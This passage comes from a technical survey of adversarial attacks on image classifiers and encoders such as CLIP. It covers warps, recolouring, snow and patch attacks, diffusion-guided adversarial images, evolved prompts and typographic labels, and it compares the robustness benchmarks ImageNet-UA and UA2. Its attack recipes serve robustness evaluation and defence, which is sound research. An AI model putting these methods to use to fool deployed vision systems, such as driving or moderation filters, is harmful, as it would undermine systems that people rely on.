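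| Who else sees the picture | Other users, who neither help nor hinder the attacker |
| What the attacker knows | The encoder's weights, but not the threshold |
| Number of attempts and computing power | Five uploads per account, several accounts, one graphics card |
| Who moves first, and whether the defender can respond | The site sets its filter first and updates it monthly |
| How common attacks are, and what each kind of error costs | One upload in 100,000; a missed photo does far more harm than a wrongly blocked one |

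## Attacks made from adjustable image changes

A threat model may allow warping or recolouring, but testing an encoder against it takes an attack that finds the most damaging warp or recolouring for each picture. Most such attacks follow one recipe. The attacker chooses a function A that alters a picture x according to adjustable settings δ, such as an angle or the brightness of each snowflake, and searches for the settings that do the most harm:

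x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The ordinary pixel attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ. For any other A, PGD needs one extra calculation. It finds how the loss responds to each colour value of x′, as before, and the chain rule turns this into a response to each setting:

∇_δ L = (∂x′/∂δ)ᵀ ∇_x′ L.

PGD then moves the settings a small step, returns them to the allowed range and renders the picture again. For this to work, A must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a setting causes a small, calculable change in the picture. The same search can attack an encoder without a classifier if the loss is the distance between embeddings, although most experiments so far have attacked classifiers.

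In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, revised 2023), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built nineteen attacks this way, eighteen of them new. Because the norm limits δ, the projection is as simple as in pixel attacks, and most of the attacks run about as fast as ordinary PGD. The same method also works for attacks that search the inputs of an image generator, with the generator as A.

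### Rotation and translation

The simplest case has three settings, an angle θ and two shifts. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels, which also makes the change differentiable. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, after which people still recognise most photographs. The team compared several ways of searching the three settings on a standard ImageNet classifier.

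| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 47.8% |
| Every point on a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings | 31.4% |

When Engstrom and colleagues attacked models by rotating and shifting images, 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced accuracy hardly more than a single random choice of angle and shift. They plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low, and PGD climbs the nearest one. In pixel attacks, by contrast, PGD runs from different starting points tend to end at similar losses. A tester who relied on PGD for rotations and shifts would have reported twice the accuracy that remained under grid search.

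Grid search cut accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4% even on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in the frame, so lost content at the edges does not explain the damage. Grid and random searches need only the network's outputs, not its weights, and ten queries per picture already do considerable harm.

Exhaustive search is feasible only because there are three settings. Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks have far more, and gradient-based search is much more effective for them. Random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

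### Warping

A flow field gives every pixel its own displacement. The pixel at (i, j) in the altered picture takes its colour from the point (i + Δu, j + Δv) in the original, again by blending the four nearest pixels. A flow field for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 settings, two per pixel. The shifted edge that exceeded every norm budget requires a displacement of one pixel.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, searched for a flow field that minimises

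L_adv + τ L_flow.

The first term of the loss falls as the network's output moves towards a chosen wrong class. The second adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and τ sets its weight. This second term is zero when the whole picture shifts sideways and large when neighbouring pixels move very differently. The attack uses the network's gradients. It succeeded on about 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and on roughly 30% to 49% when the networks had been adversarially trained against pixel changes.

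To check whether the warps were hard to see, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style pictures for two seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped version in 47% of 2,740 comparisons, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

A penalty discourages large distortions without ruling them out, so it doesn't define a fixed set of perturbations for reporting robust accuracy. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of the paper that Kaufmann and colleagues later revised, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. Their Elastic attack caps the size of each displacement at ε and then blurs the flow field, so neighbouring pixels move together. *STBA* (2024) warps only the fine detail of an image and works without white-box access by estimating the gradient from a limited number of queries.

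### Recolouring

People tolerate a large colour change more easily if it affects all similar colours alike. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) used this tendency in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* to design an attack called ReColorAdv. It applies the same function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, and the image largely keeps its outlines and shading.

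The settings are the values of f on a grid of colours, for example 25 × 25 × 25 in red, green and blue. For a colour between grid points, the program interpolates from the eight corners of the surrounding cube. A hard limit keeps each channel within 0.1 of its original value, about 25 steps on the 8-bit scale and three times the usual pixel limit of 8/255. A penalty for treating neighbouring grid colours differently keeps the recolouring smooth. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The changes looked more natural there, and a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% when the attack used red, green and blue.

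ReColorAdv needs the network's gradients. Converting every picture to greyscale first does not stop it, because the attack can still change how light or dark each colour is. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on greyscale pictures from 88.3% to 4.1%. *ColorFool* (2019), another colour attack, limits changes to the natural range of colours for each kind of region and protects regions where people notice changes most, such as a person in the scene.

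An attacker who combines several kinds of change can produce images that no single kind can. Suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.5, and the attacker may scale the brightness by up to 20% and then change each pixel by up to 0.05. The attacker can darken both pixels to 0.4 and then raise the first to 0.45. Scaling alone would keep the pixels equal, and pixel changes alone could not lower the second by 0.1. Laidlaw and Feizi tested a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training against pixel changes. Its accuracy was 53.6% under pixel changes, 59.2% under recolouring and 26.6% under warping, but 5.7% when the attacker combined all three.

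### JPEG coefficients, snow and patches

JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues changes these strengths, each by at most ε, and decodes the result. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they use a differentiable version of it. The attacked picture keeps its objects and layout. Apart from the rounding, the conversion between pixels and pattern strengths is nearly linear, so the perturbation set is still roughly a box in pixel space, but rotated and stretched. This makes the JPEG attack the most similar to the norm-bounded one.

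The Snow attack places flakes at random positions, then searches for the brightness and direction that do the most harm. It limits the strength of the snowfall, and the scene should stay visible behind the flakes. Optimised flakes are fainter than heavy random snow but do much more harm. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures, random flakes lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 74.8%, and optimised flakes lowered it to 3.1%.

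Both attacks need gradients, and using a substitute model to get them makes the attacks much less effective. In the same test, a small vision transformer averaged 60.0% accuracy over eight kinds of attack when the settings were optimised on the ResNet-50. It averaged 69.2% with random settings and 6.5% with settings optimised on the transformer itself. The test did not use known techniques for improving transfer, so a more careful attacker may do better.

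A patch attack limits where the change goes instead of how strong it is. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere,

x′ = (1 − m) x + m δ,

where the products run pixel by pixel. The colours in δ can take any value, and the budget is the patch's size and position. The label survives as long as the patch does not hide the object that the label refers to. A patch can also be a physical object, in which case it has to work from many viewpoints. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents one for infrared cameras. In its examples, CLIP labels people as "person" with probabilities of 96% or more, and after the patch as "zebra", "giraffe" or "frisbee". The same patch lowered the caption score of LLaVA-1.6 from 68.0 to 52.8, while three other patch designs lowered it only to between 61 and 64. Patches also threaten models that control robots, for which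 *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposes a defence.

### The budget on the settings

Someone must still decide how much change each of these attacks may make, and most of the attacks still express that limit as a norm. The assumption that small changes preserve the label now applies to the settings instead of the pixels. This is an improvement where A matches what people tolerate, since a budget for displacement can allow the shifted edge without allowing a repainted object. But the budgets have no common unit, so the numbers alone don't show which attack makes the larger change. In Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, the medium budget is an ℓ_2 norm of 15 for Snow and an ℓ_∞ norm of 0.05 for Wood, an attack that overlays rings like those in timber.

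Checking whether an attacked picture still shows its labelled class requires people. Kaufmann and colleagues showed attacked pictures to four raters each, who picked the class from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted. By majority vote, the raters were right on 95.4% of unaltered pictures and about 91% of attacked ones. Their accuracy was unusually low for Glitch, an attack that greys the picture and shifts its colour channels within horizontal bars. They were right on 80.2% of the Glitch pictures and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so even a perfect network could not be expected to reach 100% on this attack.

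The result of such a check also depends on the network under attack. According to OpenAI's summary of the first version, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong network, because a weak one fails earlier. Raters who see images made against a weak network may therefore approve a budget that, against a stronger network, would change the images so much that their labels no longer apply.

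### ImageNet-UA in 2019

Kang and colleagues assembled their attacks into ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unforeseen attacks, which the defender did not use in training. They trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, against eight attacks at a range of budgets. The six test attacks were JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Fog, Gabor (which covers the picture with striped noise) and an ℓ_1-bounded pixel attack.

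Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks of different strengths, so the benchmark divides by the accuracy of a specialist. For an attack A at size ε, let ATA(A, ε) be the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieves. The score for one attack uses six sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

For Elastic, the accuracies of networks trained to resist the attack run from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest and add up to 402.3 over the six sizes. A network that averages 33.5% over the same sizes scores 50, because its accuracies add up to about half that total. The range of sizes matters because a network trained against ℓ_2 changes seems to resist small warps well but fails against large ones. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

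| Training (budgets on the 0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | UAR against ℓ_∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ_∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ_∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ_∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ_∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ_2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ_2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the ℓ_∞ training budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on ℓ_∞ attacks by 16 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by more than 10. Tests with only ℓ_∞ attacks would have shown only the improvement. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks fitted ℓ_∞ changes at the expense of others. The loss of clean accuracy can't be the main cause of the drop, because the last ℓ_2 network has even lower clean accuracy and an mUAR of 50.5.

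Training against ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2 attacks together took twice as much computation as ℓ_2 training alone but raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. One of the six supposedly unforeseen attacks was itself norm-bounded, which qualifies the advantage of ℓ_2 training.

Some methods improved robustness without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes random edits of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Pretraining on about a billion images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0, a modest gain for roughly a thousand times more data.

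### ImageNet-UA in 2023

The revised benchmark uses all 1,000 classes and no longer divides a network's accuracy by that of specialists. Its score, UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracies under eight attacks, each at its medium budget. The score keeps JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, and replaces Fog and the ℓ_1 attack with Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel makes blocks of the picture look low-resolution. The other eleven attacks are for tuning defences and fuller tests. They include Prison, which optimises only the pixels inside bars laid across the picture and is the nearest equivalent of a patch attack. UA2 includes no true patch attack, rotation or colour remapping.

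| Attack | Medium budget on δ | People | DINOv2 ViT-L | ViT-B trained against ℓ_∞ | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | ℓ_∞, 3/255 | 93.4% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | ℓ_2, 0.25 | 92.0% | 42.6% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Wood | ℓ_∞, 0.05 | 91.4% | 39.7% | 47.2% | 6.3% |
| Glitch | ℓ_∞, 0.05 | 80.2% | 17.7% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | ℓ_∞, 0.1 | 93.0% | 46.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
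| Pixel | ℓ_2, 5 | 92.6% | 17.2% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| Snow | ℓ_2, 15 | 90.0% | 14.2% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Gabor | ℓ_∞, 0.04 | 93.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 0.9% |
| UA2 | | | 27.7 | 25.8 | 1.6 |

ViT-L and ViT-B are a large and a medium-sized vision transformer. With its entries sorted from highest to lowest, DINOv2's score is

(46.2 + 42.6 + 39.7 + 29.9 + 17.7 + 17.2 + 14.3 + 14.2) / 8 = 221.8 / 8 = 27.7.

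DINOv2 had no adversarial training, yet it scored higher on average than a ViT-B trained against ℓ_∞ changes of 4/255. That lead depends on one attack, Kaleidoscope. On the other seven attacks, DINOv2 averages 25.1 and the ViT-B 28.3. Kaleidoscope is also the least adversarial of the eight. In the test on 1,000 pictures, random polygons with no optimisation cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, and optimising them lowered it by only two more points, so a low score on Kaleidoscope mostly reflects trouble with clutter.

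Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ_2 training as the stronger baseline because a ResNet-50 trained that way scored 13.9, against 10.0 for one trained against ℓ_∞ changes of 8/255. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the two networks reached 39.7% and 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ_∞ network is marginally ahead, 10.4 to 10.2. An ℓ_2 ball extends equally in all directions, which may be why training on it also helps against the JPEG attack, whose allowed changes form a rotated box. However, ℓ_2 training also scored higher on the 100-class subset, 25.0 to 17.5.

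DINOv2's score may be too high for a different reason, which is that PGD searches poorly for images that fool it. Under ℓ_∞ attacks by PGD, DINOv2's accuracy hardly depends on the budget: 16.7% at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. A truly robust model's accuracy should fall as the budget grows, as an adversarially trained ResNet-50's did, from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two of AutoAttack's components, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three budgets. The eight attacks behind UA2 also search with PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7 is at best an upper bound, and a better search might lower it considerably.

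A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent. DINOv2's accuracy under ℓ_∞ attack is 27.7% in a short table of selected models but 15.3% in the table of individual attacks, and its UA2 is 27.2 in the first and 27.7 in the second. The tables also differ on whether a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was trained with a budget of 8/255 or 4/255. This report uses the scores from the table of individual attacks because its entries reproduce the averages and its 15.3% also appears in the AutoAttack comparison.

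Newer training recipes raised scores even without adversarial training. With 198 million parameters each, ConvNeXt V2 scored 19.1 and the original ConvNeXt scored 10.6. Larger networks also scored higher, though the gains shrank as size increased. One defence designed for unforeseen attacks trains the network against changes bounded by a perceptual distance, a learned measure of how different two images look. It scored 26.2 on the 100-class subset, and 29.5 with an added penalty on variation in the network's high-level features. The best norm-trained network scored 22.6 on that subset according to the paper's text, but 25.0 according to its table. Using the table's figure, the gain from perceptual training alone is only about one point.

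On the small CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, combining ℓ_∞ training with PixMix, which mixes training pictures with other images, raised the score from 37.3 to 45.1. Training with a learned noise generator gave a score of 51.1. The text compares this with 21.4 for an ℓ_2 network, but an ℓ_∞ network in the same table scored 39.8.

### Two incompatible scales and no recent scores

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 13.2 in 2019 and a UA2 of 1.6 in 2023. No formula converts one score into the other, so the eightfold gap does not measure how attack strength changed. mUAR is a percentage of a specialist's accuracy, averaged over six budgets per attack, including very small ones that most networks withstand, while UA2 is plain accuracy at one budget per attack. The 2019 attacks also had to produce a particular wrong class out of 100, whereas in 2023 any wrong answer out of 1,000 classes was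 enough. Even attacks with the same name differ, since the revision rebuilt Snow and Gabor with different settings and budgets.

As of December 2026, the preprint literature appears to contain no ImageNet-UA score for SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or any other encoder released in 2025 or 2026. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains classifiers against some of the attacks (Elastic, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope), so they cannot serve as unforeseen tests of the resulting networks. Evaluations of large encoders tend to use ℓ_∞ budgets, as Malik and colleagues do, or ordinary edits that have not been optimised. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of such edits, including compression and changes of brightness, and found them generally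 not robust. An attacker who can also search for the worst setting of each edit can do at least as much damage.

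## Attacks using generated images, natural images and written words

Rotations, warps and patches all start from a picture whose label someone already knows. An attacker who generates a picture or picks one from a photo library has no such starting point. An attack on the label y then succeeds when

O(x′) = y and f(x′) ≠ y,

where O is the ideal labeller and f is the system under attack. The attacker can compute f in a fraction of a second, but nobody can compute O, and x′ has no original whose label it could inherit. A person therefore has to look at the image, or the attacker has to trust some substitute for a person.

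### Contests judged by people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in telling birds from bicycles, with people deciding what each image shows. A defender publishes a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers get its code and weights. They may submit any image, including a photograph, a 3D rendering or the output of a generative model. An attack counts only if all the human judges agree on one label and the classifier gives the other, and one such image is enough to break the defence. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explains that a bird riding a bicycle doesn't count, and neither does random noise.

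Both rules favour the defender. Requiring the judges to agree unanimously excludes any image that confuses even one of them, so the remaining errors are ones that people would not make. A classifier can also abstain on a strange image instead of having to label it correctly. To stop classifiers from abstaining every time, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

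Brown and colleagues' Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: an ℓ_∞-bounded one, an ℓ_2-bounded one and a grid search over rotations and shifts. Each network could leave out a fifth of the images. According to the scoreboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, an undefended ResNet correctly classified 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images but only 1.6% of those with ℓ_∞ noise. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three attacks. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing the full contest. The full contest appears never to have opened, since Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a project listing updated in December 2025, dates the last change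 to the code to 17 September 2020. The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how the network would handle arbitrary images, because the organisers expected defences to overfit to the fixed attacks.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which about a hundred teams could alter ImageNet photographs in any way they liked. In the final, five people judged whether each successful image still showed the same thing and scored its quality out of five. The winning team used ordinary ℓ_∞-bounded noise. For each photograph, it looked for the smallest noise budget, between 4 and 64 on the 8-bit scale, at which the altered image fooled a set of stand-in models. The published scores imply that the winner fooled the target on about 78% of the photographs and the runner-up on about 92%, but the winner's images averaged 2.85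 for quality against the runner-up's 2.3. Because the judges compared each image with its original, the scoring favoured small changes, even though the rules set no norm bound.

### Searching a generator for images that a model misreads

An image generator G turns random numbers z and a class name or description y into a picture G(z, y). An attacker can search over z in the way that PGD searches over pixel changes, looking for

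a z such that f(G(z, y)) ≠ y.

The generator here takes the place of the human judge. The attacker assumes that the picture shows y because the prompt asked for y.

Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which produce a picture in one pass. Disturbing a GAN's inputs often spoils the picture, as Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note in *NatADiff*. Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. At each step, the attacker adds a push towards a wrong class ỹ:

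direction of the step = (towards pictures of y) + s · ∇ log p(ỹ | current picture),

where p is a classifier's probability and s sets the strength of the push. The gradient requires a classifier's weights, but a substitute can stand in for the target.

In this simple form, the push tends to add a faint pixel pattern and otherwise hardly change the picture, so the result is close to a norm-bounded attack on a synthetic original. NatADiff, the method of Collins and colleagues, avoids this in two ways. It averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens pixel patterns that work only in one exact position. It also steers the generator partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", on the reasoning that classifiers often misclassify real photographs that contain a feature of another class. A weight μ between 0 and 1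 controls how strongly the combined prompt influences the picture.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each image took about 103 seconds on one graphics card. For the results below, they took gradients from a ResNet-50, then tested the images on that network and eight other ImageNet classifiers.

| Images | Errors by the ResNet-50 | Average errors by the other eight |
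|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Photographs altered by PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| Simple diffusion attack, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| Simple diffusion attack, most similar wrong class | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, most similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% |

Two of the eight had adversarial training, and they made slightly more errors on the NatADiff images than the average.

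Part of this success is probably unrelated to the attack. The simple diffusion attack adds little more than a small perturbation, and the PGD row shows that such perturbations hardly transfer, yet the other classifiers misclassify about a third of its images. They may do badly even on Stable Diffusion's ordinary output, either because it differs from photographs or because the generator sometimes draws the wrong thing. The "unaltered" row contains photographs, so it doesn't measure this effect. A fairer measure of NatADiff is its lead over the simple attack, which is 20 to 25 points.

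Similar attacks work on image encoders. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used gradients from a small CLIP model to generate pictures of vehicles, which each target model then classified as "police car", "ambulance", "taxi" or "school bus". The attack succeeded on 97.5% of the images for the CLIP model that supplied the gradients, 47.4% for a CLIP vision transformer, 35.1% for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and 22.2% for LLaVA-1.5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 40 images, so the difference between the last two could easily be chance. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also uses a diffusion attack against image retrieval, so the target doesn't have to be a classifier.

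### When the picture no longer shows its label

The weakest part of these attacks is the assumption that the generator draws the object named in the prompt. Collins and colleagues varied the weight μ with a random wrong class as the target. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average error rate across the nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at high values some images showed both the intended object and the wrong one, and others showed only the wrong one. When only the wrong object appears, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier names the object correctly. Two standard measures of image quality improved as μ rose, so they did not reveal the problem. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting the images by hand. They also attribute part of the success rate in one result, for targeted attacks built on a large vision transformer, to visible defects.

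Closely related classes cause a less obvious version of this problem. NatADiff succeeds most often when it targets the most similar wrong class, which can be another breed when the true class is a dog breed. If the prompt asks for one breed and the generator draws something between the two, few people could say which label is right. Hu and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer falls outside a broader category containing the requested class. If the prompt asks for a great white shark, "tiger shark" doesn't count. When their attack used gradients from a ResNet-50, its success rate fell from 62.0% with the original ImageNet labels to 47.9% with the broader ones.

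The generator must also produce a second, harmless picture close to the adversarial one. If a classifier labels the harmless picture correctly and the two look alike, the adversarial picture probably shows the right object too. This is cheaper than paying people to check, but the classifier and the similarity measure are models that can make mistakes.

An attacker can also restrict what the generator may change. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, searched for road scenes in which a driving system fails to detect the road's edges. Unconstrained generation could turn a two-lane road into a one-lane road, which would make the system's new answer correct. They therefore started from a real scene, gave its road layout to the generator as a fixed input, and steered the search towards named changes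 such as a wet surface. The attack suppressed 57.7% of the detected road boundaries. Two vision-language models classified 80% to 84% of the images as realistic, but these models also use image encoders, which an attack may also mislead.

Human ratings of realism are much less favourable. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed 346 people a mixture of real photographs and photographs altered by one of six attacks. Three of the attacks recolour the image and three use diffusion models. The raters scored each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would count as imperceptible if the average scores for real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2, but the differences ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

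Natural Color Fool, a recolouring method, was both the attack people noticed most and the most effective. It fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 92% of images, compared with 8% for the least noticeable attack. Yet it ranked best of the six attacks on a combined score from eight automatic quality measures. GPT-4o was a better judge, flagging at least 87% of the altered images for four attacks, but it flagged only 29% for the least noticeable one. Because the target was adversarially trained, the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary network.

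People can judge whether an image looks altered separately from what it shows. Fazlija and colleagues asked whether images looked altered. Brown and colleagues' judges would have said what the images showed, as did the participants in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), who labelled images optimised to make two classifiers disagree. An obviously synthetic image of a bird still shows a bird, and it remains a valid attack on any system that nobody monitors. Whether the image must also pass as real depends on the threat model.

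### Photographs that models already get wrong

The test set attack needs only an ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies. SigLIP 2 misclassifies about one ImageNet photograph in seven, although some of those errors are due to mistakes in ImageNet's labels.

ImageNet-A is a ready-made collection of such photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered images of 200 ImageNet classes from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a photograph stayed in the set only if ResNet-50 networks misclassified it and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. This left 7,500 images, which people label correctly about 90% of the time.

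Collins and colleagues examined which parts of three of these photographs cause a ResNet-50 to misclassify them. The network appears to mistake a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplough, a snail with a dark shadow for a cockroach and a box-shaped power switch for a pay phone. Separately trained networks can learn the same shortcuts, because snowploughs appear beside snow in most photo collections. This would explain why a photograph that fools one network often fools others.

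The filter also limits what an evaluator can learn from a score on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 does badly because the photographs were chosen for its mistakes. A high score from a newer encoder shows that it avoids the particular shortcuts that led to those mistakes. An attacker would run the same filter on the new encoder and find a different set of photographs that it misclassifies.

### Prompts evolved to cause errors

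Jia and colleagues also tested images from prompts that an algorithm had evolved to cause errors, a method they took from earlier work. The algorithm starts with 20 descriptions for each of ten animals and generates pictures from each one with an open model called Z-Image. It then scores each prompt p by the share of its pictures that a classifier gets wrong:

ASR(p) = misclassified pictures from p / all pictures from p.

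The algorithm recombines the prompts over eight generations, occasionally changing a word. One resulting prompt describes "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The classifier misclassified more than 84% of the pictures generated from the evolved prompts. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. An attacker can then reuse a successful prompt to generate as many new pictures as needed.

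The search also scores each picture by its CLIP similarity to a plain description such as "a photo of a cat", to ensure that it still shows the right animal. This is an odd check to use in a test of CLIP, because a picture that CLIP completely misclassified would score badly. The search should therefore favour pictures that CLIP still partly recognises, yet CLIP labelled only 38.25% of the test images correctly. Either CLIP's weakness extends well beyond the pictures that the check would reject, or many of the pictures are hard for anyone to label. Human labels for the same pictures would show which explanation is right.

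### Written words

The easiest attack is typographic, such as sticking a piece of paper with the word "dog" on it next to a cat. It needs only a plausible wrong label, whereas an optimised patch needs gradients from some model. The attack works because training on captions encourages an encoder to recognise written words. Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name over a shop or the title on a book cover. Hundreds of captions in a batch may fit a picture of a shop, but the name on the sign can identify the right one.

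CLIP's loss does not require the encoder to separate a written word from the object it names. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a sign that reads "dog" can both have captions containing "dog", so training moves both image embeddings towards similar text embeddings. In zero-shot classification, CLIP can then classify a cat with a "dog" label on it as a dog. Training an encoder without text, as with DINOv2, does not reward it in the same way for connecting written words with objects.

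Jia and colleagues tested how wrong labels in images affect models. Their RTA-100 dataset has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, with printed or handwritten wrong labels attached. They also used ImageNet pictures with wrong class names pasted on digitally. For CLIP, the most influential regions of the image shifted from the object to the text. SigLIP 2 was less affected when the object was clear, but it still relied on the words when the object was hard to recognise. CLIP models fine-tuned against norm-bounded attacks scored 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP. Added text also reduced accuracy when models answered questions about images or outlined objects in them.

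Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads, each of which combines information from the image patches in its own way. Jia and colleagues found that some heads in CLIP respond disproportionately to text, and they recommend removing those heads. They found no heads consistently responsible for the errors on ImageNet-A or the evolved-prompt images, so removing heads is unlikely to help there.

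Earlier defences intervene at other points:

- Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, learn a projection of the embedding that keeps the visual content and discards the spelling.
- Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Open-Vocabulary Models by Interpolating Weights*, fine-tune the encoder on images with misleading text, then average the new weights with the old ones to preserve its other abilities.
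- Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, leave the encoder unchanged and learn an extra word vector to place before each class name.

The third method protects only systems that compare images with class names, because the image embedding stays the same. The first two change the embedding, but an encoder that ignores text is of little use to a chatbot that has to read menus and road signs. The chatbot's developer has to decide when the words in a picture should count. The developer can remove text that lies away from the object. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that some people write a false location on their photographs to stop AI models from working out where they took them, and that simple cropping can remove this protection.

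### Access, cost, visibility and labels compared

| Attack | Access to a model | Cost | What an observer sees | Reliability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator search | Weights of the target or a substitute | About 7 seconds per image for Hu and colleagues, 103 for Collins and colleagues | A synthetic picture, sometimes with defects | Low until people check each image |
| Filtered photographs | Answers from the target or a substitute | Collecting and labelling many photographs | An ordinary photograph | High; people agree with about 90% of ImageNet-A's labels |
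| Evolved prompts | Answers from the target or a substitute | Many pictures per prompt during the search, then one generation per image | A synthetic picture, often of an odd scene | Medium; depends on how well the generator follows the prompt |
| Misleading words | None | Pen and paper | The words, in plain view | Very high if the words leave the object visible |

An evaluator who can't pay for human raters can still run the typographic test and trust the labels. An evaluator running a generator search should budget for raters' time from the start, because a success rate without their labels mixes the encoder's errors with the generator's.

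## Choosing a pretrained encoder to start from

Few developers can afford to pretrain an encoder on billions of images, so most start from a public one and add defences to it. The size, training images and pretraining objective of a public encoder affect how well it copes with altered pictures, even before anyone trains it against attacks. Choosing a better encoder helps much less when an attacker searches for the most damaging change.

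### Thirty-six models under the same fixed changes

The broadest comparison comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 models, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on six families of changes:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a translucent overlay of circles, at four strengths
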